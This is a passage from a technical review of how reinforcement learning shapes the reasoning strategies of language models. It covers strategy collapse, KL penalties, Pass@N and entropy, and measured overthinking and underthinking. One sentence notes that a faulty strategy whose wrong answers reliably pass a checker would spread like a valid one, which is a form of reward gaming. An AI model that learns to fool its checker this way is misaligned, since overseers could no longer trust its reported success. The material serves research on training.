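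Chen and colleagues prove that training is quick when the model's average accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every strategy except the best. Otherwise, their upper bound on training time can grow faster than exponentially as the best strategy's starting share shrinks, though actual training may be faster than the bound. The dependence on starting share suggests why supervised fine-tuning helps, since a few worked examples of the best strategy can raise that share.

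They also tested the idea on number puzzles, long sums and competition-style mathematics. To measure the success rate of each pattern of reasoning, they gave the model the start of an answer that followed the pattern and let it finish, similar to the no-choice condition in experiments with children. After reinforcement learning, the model used the more successful patterns more often, while each pattern's success rate sometimes hardly changed. However, some of these patterns were not different strategies in the sense used here, since those for the long sums differed in the number of lines of working.

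The success rate $r_i$ in the equation is really the rate at which a strategy's answers pass the checker. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find in *Rate or Fate?* that a checker's mistakes only slow learning as long as it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. If it is more likely to accept a wrong answer, training makes the model worse. Their result assumes that the checker is equally likely to pass any wrong answer. But a faulty strategy whose wrong answers reliably passed the checker would have a high $r_i$ and spread like a good one.

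### Equally good strategies also drift apart

Suppose two strategies always work and a third never does, with starting shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The average reward is 0.8, and the scores change at these rates:

- commoner valid strategy: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.10
- rarer valid strategy: 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.06
- invalid strategy: 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16

Both valid strategies gain at the expense of the invalid one, but the commoner one gains more.

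| Training time | Commoner valid strategy | Rarer valid strategy | Invalid strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| about 12 | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| about 63 | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| about 575 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.1% |

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds in general. Strategies with less than the highest success rate die out, and among the best ones, the share of whichever starts out most common keeps growing relative to the others. In this example, its share eventually approaches 100%. But if every strategy succeeded equally often, each $r_i$ would equal *J* and no score would change, so the drift slows almost to a halt as the invalid strategy disappears. A training run of ordinary length may stop with both valid strategies still in use.

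The factor $p_i$ in the learning rule causes the narrowing. The reward itself doesn't favor dropping the rarer strategy, since accuracy would be just as high with both. Barzdukas and colleagues note that a different method, the natural gradient, follows the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. Under that equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average, so two equally good strategies would keep their 5:3 ratio and end at 62.5% and 37.5%.

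GRPO divides the advantages by their standard deviation. On a single question, this changes every strategy's rate by the same factor, so it affects how fast the shares move but not where they go. Rad and colleagues reach the same winner-takes-all conclusion for GRPO, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) extends the argument to two related algorithms, GSPO and DAPO.

Experiments support the prediction. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built tasks with many correct solutions that a program can tell apart without judging the wording. They measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. For a three-billion-weight Qwen model, reinforcement learning reduced this chance in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the Python tasks, the model at first solved 73 of 128 problems in more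 than one way, but after one form of training it did so for 22.

The strongest models can also show very little variety in their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol got all of its 1,024 answers to a set of graph-colouring problems right, but 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem were the same colouring. This result doesn't compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show that the training was responsible. It also measures variety in answers rather than strategies, and one strategy may produce different colourings. Some of the other tasks, such as the algebra problems, do distinguish between routes to a single answer.

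### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training runs subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the penalty has weight β and each strategy's success rate stays fixed, the best possible probabilities are

$$p_i^{*} = \frac{p_i^{(0)}\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{(0)}\, e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

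where $p_i^{(0)}$ is the starting probability. Take the strategies with success rates of 0.9 and 0.6 again, but let the better one start at only 20%. With β = 0.1, its weight is 0.2 × e⁹, or about 1,621, and the other's is 0.8 × e⁶, or about 323. The better strategy ends at 1,621 out of 1,944, which is 83%.

| Weight of the penalty, β | Final share of the better strategy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 40% |
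| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

A strong penalty therefore preserves variety partly by keeping worse strategies in use. Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical value for the penalty, and at that value the better strategy would be used almost every time.

Equally good strategies have the same $e^{r/\beta}$, so the KL penalty preserves their starting ratio. In the example with two valid strategies, they would end at 62.5% and 37.5% even with a very small β. With no penalty, the more common one would displace the other. Sinha and colleagues argue that outcomes collapse regardless of the KL penalty, but their equation omits the penalty from the objective.

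In practice, a tiny penalty may act too slowly to matter. When the invalid strategy has fallen to 1% and the valid ones are at 78% and 21%, the reward raises the more common one's share about fifty times as strongly as a penalty of 0.001 lowers it. The formula describes where training would end if it ran long enough, and a run that stops earlier can look much more like one without a penalty.

### Two kinds of problem

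So far the model has had one set of scores for all problems. If it can instead tell two kinds of problem apart and has separate scores for each, the rule applies to each kind separately, and the best strategy for each kind takes over within it. This is routing, and it comes from the same process that makes one strategy spread everywhere when all problems share scores.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' single-strategy models show how much accuracy depends on distinguishing the kinds of problem. At the success rates those models reached after training, a model that could distinguish them could get nearly 98% right. Without that ability, its best option would be to use forward reasoning on everything, which would get about 55% right.

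Most real cases probably lie in between, with problems that share some features but not others. Suppose 90% of practice problems are of one kind, each kind has its own best strategy with an equally large advantage, and half of any change learned on one kind carries over to the other. At the start, training on the rare problems pushes the model's scores for them towards the right strategy with a strength of 0.10, while training on the common problems pushes those scores the wrong way with a strength of 0.45. The model therefore gets worse at choosing on the rare kind at first. Once it has settled on a strategy for the common kind, that wrong push fades, and training on the rare problems can correct the mistake if the model still uses the right strategy on them occasionally. This could be why Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model did well even with a 90/10 mixture. It may also be why most of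 their runs with a higher learning rate did badly, since large early steps could make a useful strategy too rare to recover.

The conflicting training results mostly fit this account. One strategy spread in the experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, where the problems gave the model little reason to route. Routing emerged in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task, where the problems did give the model a reason to route.

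The account does not explain why extra pretraining examples led one of Zhao and colleagues' models to converge on its less accurate format. If only the starting shares and success rates mattered, the extra examples should not have changed which format the model converged on. Perhaps they made that format easier to improve or reinforce, which an equation with fixed success rates cannot represent.

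### Which strategies survive on an unseen problem

A model also has to choose strategies for problems it never practised. Cheng and colleagues extend the mathematics to this case by describing each problem *x* with a list of features, φ(*x*). The overlap between a new problem *x′* and a training problem $x_i$ is

$$c(x', x_i) = \frac{\langle \phi(x'), \phi(x_i) \rangle}{\lVert \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}$$

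where the top line multiplies the two lists feature by feature and adds up the results. A strategy's support on the new problem is the total overlap with all the training problems it can solve. Let *S* be the strategy or strategies with the most support, *M* the strategies that work on the new problem, and π₀ the starting model's probabilities for that problem. In the limit of a very small KL penalty, the theorem gives the probability that the trained model picks a working strategy:

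$$P(\text{working strategy}) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Training removes every strategy outside *S* and keeps the rest in their original proportions. The training problems determine which strategies remain, so the remaining strategies may all fail on the new problem.

For example, suppose a model starts by using strategies A, B and C on 30%, 20% and 50% of its attempts at a new problem, and only B works. One training problem, with an overlap of 0.6, can be solved with A or B. Another, with an overlap of 0.3, can be solved only with A. The support is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. Training leaves the model using only A, so its success rate on the new problem falls from 20% to zero, even though B was also rewarded in training. If B had worked on both training problems, A and B would have had equal support and ended at 60% and 40%, doubling the success rate.

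The all-or-nothing result comes from letting the penalty shrink towards zero. With β = 0.1, B would still make up about 3% of attempts in the first case.

Barzdukas and colleagues produced an extreme version of this in a small Gemma model. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, and the model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were otherwise identical. The model could read the labels, but this training never rewarded it for answering as Bob when it saw a B. The researchers had deliberately trained the characters into the model, so the experiment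 shows that this can happen but not how common it is. They got the same pattern when one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese.

The theorem could account for Cheng and colleagues' mixed results on tasks outside mathematics, but a direct test would require measuring the overlaps and predicting the changes in advance. Cheng and colleagues also prove that imitation can narrow a model more than reinforcement learning does, because reinforcement learning supports every strategy that solves a training problem, while supervised fine-tuning supports only those in the demonstrations.

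### How Pass@N can rise or fall

Suppose that before training, a model picks a working strategy 20% of the time on each of ten test questions, and that every answer with a working strategy is correct. Its Pass@1 is 20%, and its Pass@64 is almost 100%. Training then makes the model certain to pick a working strategy on six questions and removes every working strategy on the other four. Pass@1 triples to 60%, while Pass@64 falls to 60%.

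Cheng and colleagues' theorem on Pass@N gives general conditions for such a fall. If at least a proportion α of the questions lose every working strategy, and the starting model's chance of success was at or below ln(4/α)/*N* on no more than α/4 of all questions, then Pass@N falls by more than α/2. In the example, α is 0.4 and the threshold is 3.6%, so the theorem guarantees a fall of more than 20 percentage points, and the actual fall is 40.

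Pass@N can rise if training makes very rare strategies common. A model that succeeds on 0.01% of its attempts at a question has only about a 10% chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts. Suppose training removes most of its strategies, and those that remain, including the one that works, originally made up 0.05% of attempts. The working strategy now accounts for a fifth of attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly include a success, even though the model has learned no new strategy.

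### Falling entropy

Researchers often follow the narrowing of a model's choices through entropy, the measure of spread that Rahman and Shrager used for a child's possible answers. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) among the analyses that link falling entropy to some reasoning patterns becoming more common. For the simple model here, entropy changes at the rate

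$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\log_2 p_i,\ \frac{ds_i}{dt}\right)$$

where Cov is the covariance, weighted by how often the model uses each strategy. Entropy falls when the scores of common strategies are rising fastest, and it can rise when a rare strategy does well. If the better of two strategies starts at 20%, entropy climbs from 0.72 bits to 1 bit as its share reaches half, then falls to 0.08 bits when its share reaches 99%.

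A fall in entropy can also be a good sign. In the example with two valid strategies, entropy drops from 1.49 to 0.82 bits by the time the invalid strategy is down to 1%. Among the valid strategies alone, it drops only from 0.95 to 0.74 bits, so most of the total fall comes from losing the invalid strategy. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) measures entropy over correct solutions only, so losing an invalid strategy doesn't count as lost diversity.

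A researcher who measures strategy entropy only problem by problem could mistake good strategy selection for collapse. A model that always uses forward reasoning on one kind of problem and backward reasoning on another has zero entropy on any single problem, just like a model with only one strategy. Its entropy over an even mixture of the two kinds is 1 bit.

### Assumptions that real training breaks

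Chen and colleagues assume that each strategy's success rate never changes, so the most accurate strategy comes to dominate. Cheng and colleagues assume that with practice the model can learn to carry out every working strategy nearly perfectly, so all working strategies end up equally good. Neither assumption fits Krishnamurthy and colleagues' results, in which practice on inversion problems greatly improved backward reasoning but not forward reasoning.

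The equations also assume a fixed list of strategies. Rad and colleagues point out that a strategy with zero probability can never appear, because the model has no successes to reinforce. But Abdulsalam and colleagues observed merged steps that formed during training, and a fixed list of whole strategies doesn't account for new ones built this way from familiar parts.

Cheng and colleagues' theorem requires the training problems to have independent features, so that the model could in principle learn a different preference for each one. Meeting this requirement for the 48,000 problems in their experiment would take at least 48,000 features. The theorem also assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas reinforcement learning changes the network that produces them and could make two kinds of problem easier or harder to tell apart.

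Perhaps the most important simplification is that every update uses exact averages, while real training estimates them from a small sample of answers. If a model uses a strategy on 2% of its attempts, a group of 16 answers will contain no example of it 72% of the time, and the strategy can vanish by chance. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested a remedy that keeps one correct example of each solution the model has found and trains on all of them equally often. In models of three sizes, this raised both the share of problems solved within eight attempts and the variety of correct solutions.

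## Measurements of overthinking and underthinking

Labelling a trace by its main strategy leaves out the model's choice of how long to continue. After each step, a model can answer, check its work, continue or try another approach. A child who remembers that 3 + 9 is 12 faces a similar choice between answering and counting to make sure. In Lieder and Griffiths's terms, another step is worthwhile if the expected gain in reward outweighs the time it takes. Token counts can't show how well models make this choice, because a long trace may be wasteful or necessary.

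### Thirteen answers to 2 + 3

The best-known example of overthinking comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024). When asked to add 2 and 3, early reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary language models (1,953% more). One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, reached the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, solving the problem 13 times. It counted objects, checked by subtraction and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

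Chen and colleagues then looked at three sets of school and competition problems. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. The later solutions generally took up over 40% of the text.

Some of that checking was reasonable, since it isn't clear in advance which first answers are wrong. But the models checked more on easier problems, where it was less necessary. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the easier MATH500 problems and 3.0 on the harder ones, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. Children, by contrast, use slow backup strategies mainly on the sums they find hard. The models' traces still got longer on harder problems, but only because each solution took more tokens.

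### Approaches abandoned too early

Some of the same researchers soon described the opposite fault, underthinking. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* that, on the AIME 2024 competition problems, reasoning models' wrong answers contained 225% more tokens and 418% more changes of approach than their right ones. In one trace, QwQ began with a workable approach, dropped it after 411 tokens, tried 24 other lines of reasoning and ended at 7,681 tokens with a guess.

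Wang and colleagues tested whether abandoned approaches would have worked by showing two other models each approach and the correct answer, and asking whether the approach could lead to that answer. By this test, over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one promising approach. That figure is probably too high. In a check of the method, the two models wrongly approved 18% of the approaches that had ended in a wrong answer. If such mistakes were independent, a response with six approaches that could not work would still have a 70% chance of appearing to contain a promising one.

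Changing the models' behaviour gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues made words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each line of reasoning. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 73.8% to 74.8%. Some changes of approach were therefore preventing QwQ from reaching correct answers, though its gain amounts to less than two questions on a 30-question test. R1 gained less than QwQ even though its use of these words fell more, from 13.8 to 5.7 per answer, compared with 16.1 to 13.9 for QwQ.

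### Hard problems and long traces

Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers cannot by itself show that long traces do harm, because hard problems produce both long traces and errors. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also finds that wrong answers are longer, and gives difficulty as the likely reason.

Suppose a model spends 1,000 tokens on every easy problem and gets 95% right, and spends 10,000 on every hard problem and gets 30% right. With equal numbers of each, its right answers average 3,160 tokens and its wrong answers average 9,400. The wrong answers are about three times as long, although length has no effect on accuracy in this example.

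One remedy is to compare several answers to the same question, as *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) does. On mathematics tests, choosing the shortest answer instead of a random one raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the tests.

Differences between questions can't explain this correlation, but it doesn't show that cutting an answer short would improve it. An attempt that goes wrong early may become long because the model runs into a contradiction and tries to repair it. Developers can still use the correlation without knowing its cause. When Wang and colleagues took the shortest of 16 answers from DeepSeek-R1 to each AIME 2024 question, it was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the most common answer and 73.8%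 for a single attempt.

### Where length makes a difference

He and colleagues measured which questions show a link between answer length and accuracy. They sampled 64 answers to each question from three Qwen3 models, using grade-school problems (GSM8K) and MATH500. They called a question easy if the model got it right more than 75% of the time, hard if 25% or less, and partially solvable in between.

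A normal length for one question may be far too long for another, so they compared each answer with the correct answers to the same question:

$$z = \frac{L - \operatorname{mean}(L_{\text{correct}})}{\operatorname{std}(L_{\text{correct}})}$$

where *L* is the answer's length in tokens. If a question's correct answers average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, an answer of 3,000 tokens has a *z* of +2.

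On partially solvable questions, accuracy peaked when *z* was around zero or slightly below, and fell for much shorter and much longer answers. Accuracy on easy questions stayed high at nearly every length, dropping slightly for very long answers, and accuracy on hard questions was low at every length. Two Gemma 4 models and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed broadly the same pattern, though less clearly.

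Part of this result is unavoidable, because the smallest Qwen3 model got 950 of its 1,129 easy GSM8K questions right in all 64 attempts, and accuracy on such questions can't vary with length. The peak is more informative because it means that some failed attempts were unusually short and others unusually long. If wrong answers were just longer than right ones, accuracy would fall steadily with length.

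Based on the counts that He and colleagues give for the other two groups, only 20 to 36 of the 500 MATH500 questions fell in the middle, partially solvable group, depending on the model. The comparison also uses attempts that the models ended themselves, so it has the same cause-and-effect problem as choosing the shortest answer. He and colleagues also trained models with rewards for length, which is a more direct test.

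Their results show why "harder problems need more thought" is too simple. It confuses how much reasoning a solution requires with how much further reasoning would help. Solutions to harder problems tend to be longer. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that the best length for several small Qwen2.5 models rose steadily from grade-school problems to the hardest levels of MATH. But suppose doubling the length of a trace raises the chance of success from 98% to 99% on an easy problem, from 40% to 60% on a middling one and from 1% to 2% on a very hard one. The extra tokens help far more on the middling problem, even though the very hard one requires the most reasoning.

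Which problems are moderately difficult depends on the model, just as a child may count to solve 3 + 9 at one age and recall the answer at another. The theory in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts that the best reasoning length gets shorter as models become more capable. In the paper's experiments, the hardest AIME problems had no clear best length, and longer reasoning could lower accuracy on them.

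Hu and colleagues cite evidence that trace length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, not how complex it is. A model may therefore write a long trace for an easy but unfamiliar problem.

### Reaching the right answer and leaving it

A model can also reach the right answer and then change it to a wrong one. To measure how often this happens, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut each trace off at every line break and added a sentence announcing that the model had suddenly got the answer, which forced it to give one. The minimum reasoning needed is the shortest opening part of the trace after which the model answers correctly. Anything beyond it is "verbose" overthinking if the final answer is still right, and "harmful" overthinking if it is wrong.

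| Model and test | Final answer correct | Correct at some point | Left a correct answer | Average steps in full trace | Average steps to first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% | 514.2 | 144.9 |

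Qwen3 had reached the right answer at some point on four-fifths of the AIME questions it finally got wrong. Models that answer questions about pictures had the same problem, usually at lower rates. In one example, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then misread the picture and changed its answer to five.

These rates probably overstate how often models abandon an answer they had worked out. A forced answer can be a guess, just as a child interrupted halfway through counting might say "12" without trusting it, and a long trace gives the model many chances to guess right. On a question with four options, eight independent guesses would include the right one 90% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without answer options (24% of solved questions, compared with 11%), where lucky guesses are less likely. This is a good reason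 to think guessing doesn't explain all of the harmful overthinking, although the two kinds of question may differ in other ways.

Hu and colleagues also describe research in which reflection within a trace mostly confirmed the model's answer. This is compatible with the findings of Caldarella and colleagues if many of the correct answers they counted were ones the models had never stated.

Stopping a model at its first correct answer requires already knowing the answer, so Caldarella and colleagues instead stopped the picture models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%.

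They also report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. This increase is hard to accept because accuracy plus the harmful rate is the share of questions on which the model was ever right, and shortening the same traces can't increase that share. Yet the reported figures add up to 76.6% for the full traces and 82.7% for the shortened ones. The loss of accuracy alone shows that an answer can stop changing and still be wrong.

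### Why accuracy might fall with length

Across ten tasks and a range of models, *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that accuracy rises up to a "critical length" and then falls. There are two main explanations for the decline.

*When More is Less* (Wu et al.) attributes the fall to errors that accumulate across steps. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each one easier but adds more chances to make a mistake. The table uses invented error rates to show how this could produce a peak.

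| Steps | Chance of error at each step | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 30% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% |
| 20 | 2% | 67% |
| 40 | 1.25% | 60% |
| 100 | 1.04% | 35% |

Another explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that a model's attention becomes more thinly spread as its trace grows, so later steps are more likely to go wrong than earlier ones. They write the chance of an error at step *d* as

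$$\varepsilon(d) = \varepsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the basic error rate and $\gamma/L_{\text{eff}}$ is the increase with each step. For GPT-4o, they use 2% for the basic rate and 0.1 percentage points for the increase.

| Steps | Chance of no error if the rate stays at 2% | Chance of no error if the rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 77% |
| 22 | 64% | 50% |
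| 30 | 55% | 34% |
| 50 | 37% | 10% |

GPT-4o's actual accuracy was 78% on puzzles needing 10 moves and 34% on those needing 30. Guo and colleagues fitted the equation to these results, so the close match between them is not independent support for the equation.

Guo and colleagues tried to separate the explanations with puzzles in which a model must turn one ordering of items into another by swapping neighbours. They argue that if models fail because they tend to reason for the wrong length of time, training on solutions of the ideal length should raise accuracy by at least five points. This training raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-weight Llama model by 0.9 points. Encouraging twelve models to reason for longer added 0.6 to 1.2 points, and telling them the ideal number of moves added 5.7 on average.

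These results make it unlikely that a poor choice of length was the main problem on these puzzles. But they don't show which of the two explanations is right, since both involve errors in carrying out the steps. Guo and colleagues themselves framed the rival account as a preference for the wrong length, and Wu and colleagues had made no prediction about fine-tuning. The training experiment also used only one small model and 5,000 examples.

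In a statistical test, a rising error rate fit GPT-4o's results better than a constant one. However, the test compared puzzles that needed different numbers of moves, and the longer ones may be harder to plan. Guo and colleagues also estimate that the spreading of attention they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. A more direct test would give a model the same step early in a trace and again after a long stretch of correct but irrelevant text. If attention is the cause, the model should make more errors the second time.

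### Changes of approach within a trace

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that changing approach often hurts, but reports on DeepSeek-R1 had drawn attention to "aha moments", when a model stops, reconsiders and gets the answer right. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines how common these moments are in over a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama models, taken at many points during GRPO training. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding a car out of a crowded grid. A program looked for cues such as "wait", and GPT-4o judged whether the approach had really changed.

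Changes occurred in about 6.3% of traces and did not become more common with training. Across all the smallest model's traces, accuracy was 2.6% with a change and 16.4% without one. This comparison is misleading because changes were most common in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a change.

In mathematics, the same model was right on 14.4% of traces where it changed approach and 32.7% of those where it didn't. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8, so over half of it seems to come from models changing approach more often on hard problems. Changing approach may not cause the remaining gap either, because a model has more reason to try something else when an attempt is already going badly. On crosswords, they found no clear difference between attempts at the same clue with and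 without a change.

The rates depend heavily on what counts as a change. The paper gives conflicting figures for DeepSeek-R1, at most 0.25% of traces in one place and about 5% in another. Wang and colleagues counted an average of 13.8 switching words per R1 answer on AIME.

The models' own changes were not reliably helpful even when the models were uncertain. Among the 20% of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, where the models were least sure what to write next, traces with a change were still less accurate than those without one, though the difference was no longer clear after adjustment.

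Prompting the smallest model to reconsider worked better. After each first attempt, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told the model, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The gain was larger when the model had been uncertain. On crosswords, the gain was less than half a percentage point. The experiment doesn't show that the model changed its approach on the second attempt, and the instruction to work step by step may have helped by itself.

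Discouraging changes of approach helped in one experiment and prompting reconsideration helped in another, but the experiments used different models and intervened at different times. Wang and colleagues kept models from dropping an approach they had barely started, while the request to reconsider came after a complete attempt.

Measurements of strategy changes should test whether a learner changes approach when the current one is poor. Ardiale and Lemaire assigned each child's starting strategy, so they could show that older children were better at this. The models chose their own starting strategies, so their changes might look harmful only because they followed bad starts. A comparable experiment would begin a model's trace with a good or a poor approach, chosen at random, and record how often the model abandons each.

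### Puzzles that become too long

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models wrote less as problems became too hard for them. The researchers used puzzles whose size they could adjust, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

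"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model it was built from. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better with fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. Reasoning models often found the solution to a small puzzle early, then went on exploring wrong solutions. Their reasoning traces grew longer as puzzles grew, but became shorter again near the point of failure, even though the models were well below their token limit.

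*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) also suggests that easy questions need little reasoning. Without its reasoning mode, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 97.4% of the benchmark's easy questions correctly but only 32.1% of the hard ones. The benchmark combines performance on both sets into one score and penalizes unnecessary reasoning on easy questions. Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral Small, scored 11.2, while its non-reasoning model, Mistral Small, scored 16.6.

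The shorter traces near failure may be underthinking, but only if more reasoning would have helped. Results from He and colleagues on hard questions suggest that it might not have. Researchers could test this directly by making the models continue reasoning and checking whether they solve more puzzles.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the puzzles measured the ability to write out long lists of moves. With 15 disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens a move, the list would need about 164,000 tokens, but Shojaee and colleagues allowed only 64,000. The comment reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models were asked for a program that prints the moves instead, they answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. It also points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi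 is easy to work out.

These tests were preliminary, and a model could recall a Tower of Hanoi program from its training data, since it is a standard programming exercise. The token limit also doesn't directly explain why traces became shorter while models still had room to continue. But the reply shows that models that can't list the moves may still know a method for producing them. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models an explicit algorithm didn't help, which also suggests that the problem is carrying out the steps rather than knowing what to do.

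Both papers date from June 2025, and there are now stronger models, so the puzzle sizes at which those models failed are not limits on current ones. Guo and colleagues included somewhat newer models in their experiments. On puzzles needing more than 20 swaps, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 34.8% of the time by reasoning alone and 41.3% when told the ideal number of moves. When it could use a program to do the search, it was right 93.6% of the time.

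## Training experiments on the length of reasoning

Researchers can repeat a training run and change only the reward, the problems or the algorithm. These experiments give better evidence of why a model writes too much or stops too early than comparing long and short answers from a finished model, which can't show the cause.

### The length term in GRPO

GRPO averages each answer's update over the answer's tokens, so the push on a single token is the advantage divided by the length. In the earlier example with three correct answers out of eight, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.77. The push on each token is therefore −0.00154 in a 500-token wrong answer and −0.000154, a tenth as strong, in a 5,000-token one.

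Suppose two wrong answers begin with the same 400 tokens. One then concludes within another 100, while the other continues with "wait" and reaches a total of 5,000. Where the two diverge, training lowers the probability of concluding ten times as strongly as the probability of "wait", so the model becomes more likely to continue. Among correct answers, the shorter one gets the stronger boost, so the model becomes more likely to conclude. The term should therefore lengthen wrong answers in particular.

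Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested this by training a small Qwen2.5 model on MATH problems with and without the division by length. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Without the division, length levelled off, and wrong answers on the tests were much shorter, while accuracy was similar. But Liu and colleagues also removed the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

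*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) kept the standard deviation and compared two ways of averaging over tokens. One divides by each answer's length, and the other divides by the total length of all answers in the group. With the first method, a Qwen3 base model's wrong answers became much longer than its right ones. A model that had already learned to write long traces trained stably with either method, probably because its answers to the same question were more similar in length.

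The length term is therefore one cause of longer answers, but it can't be the only one, because answers also grew in Liu and colleagues' corrected run while the reward was rising. *Re²* (2026) reports steady growth under DAPO, an algorithm that divides by the group's total length. Wrong answers were again longer than right ones, and many of the wrong answers were attempts to fix a flawed beginning.

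In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) reject Liu and colleagues' explanation. They point out that dividing by length does not make a longer answer's total penalty smaller, because the penalty is added up over more tokens. That is correct, but whether the model concludes or writes "wait" depends on the penalty on a single token, which is smaller in the longer answer. They propose instead that a wrong answer lowers the probability of the token that ended it, making the model less likely to stop there. But the same update also lowers the probability of every token that continued the answer, so this doesn't clearly favour longer answers either.

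### Unsolvable problems, missing easy problems and free tokens

Fatemi and colleagues also tested whether problems a model can't solve make its answers longer. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on four olympiad problems it had never solved. Under PPO, with a reward of −0.5 for every wrong answer, its answers grew longer during training. PPO as they used it concentrates the final penalty on the last few dozen tokens and then averages the loss over the whole answer, so a longer wrong answer has a smaller average loss.

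Under GRPO, training on unsolvable problems made answers collapse to fewer than 80 tokens. Because every answer was wrong, only the penalty for drifting from the starting model still affected training. Fatemi and colleagues think short answers incur less of that penalty. Unsolvable problems can therefore lengthen or shorten answers, depending on the algorithm.

On problems that the model solved 16% to 38% of the time, both algorithms made answers shorter as accuracy rose. Fatemi and colleagues therefore recommend a second phase of training on a few problems of this kind. After PPO training on eight such problems, the smaller model's answers shortened from an average of 6,848 tokens to 3,119 across four tests, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The rise came entirely from multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by one to three points on all three mathematics tests,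 as it did for a larger model.

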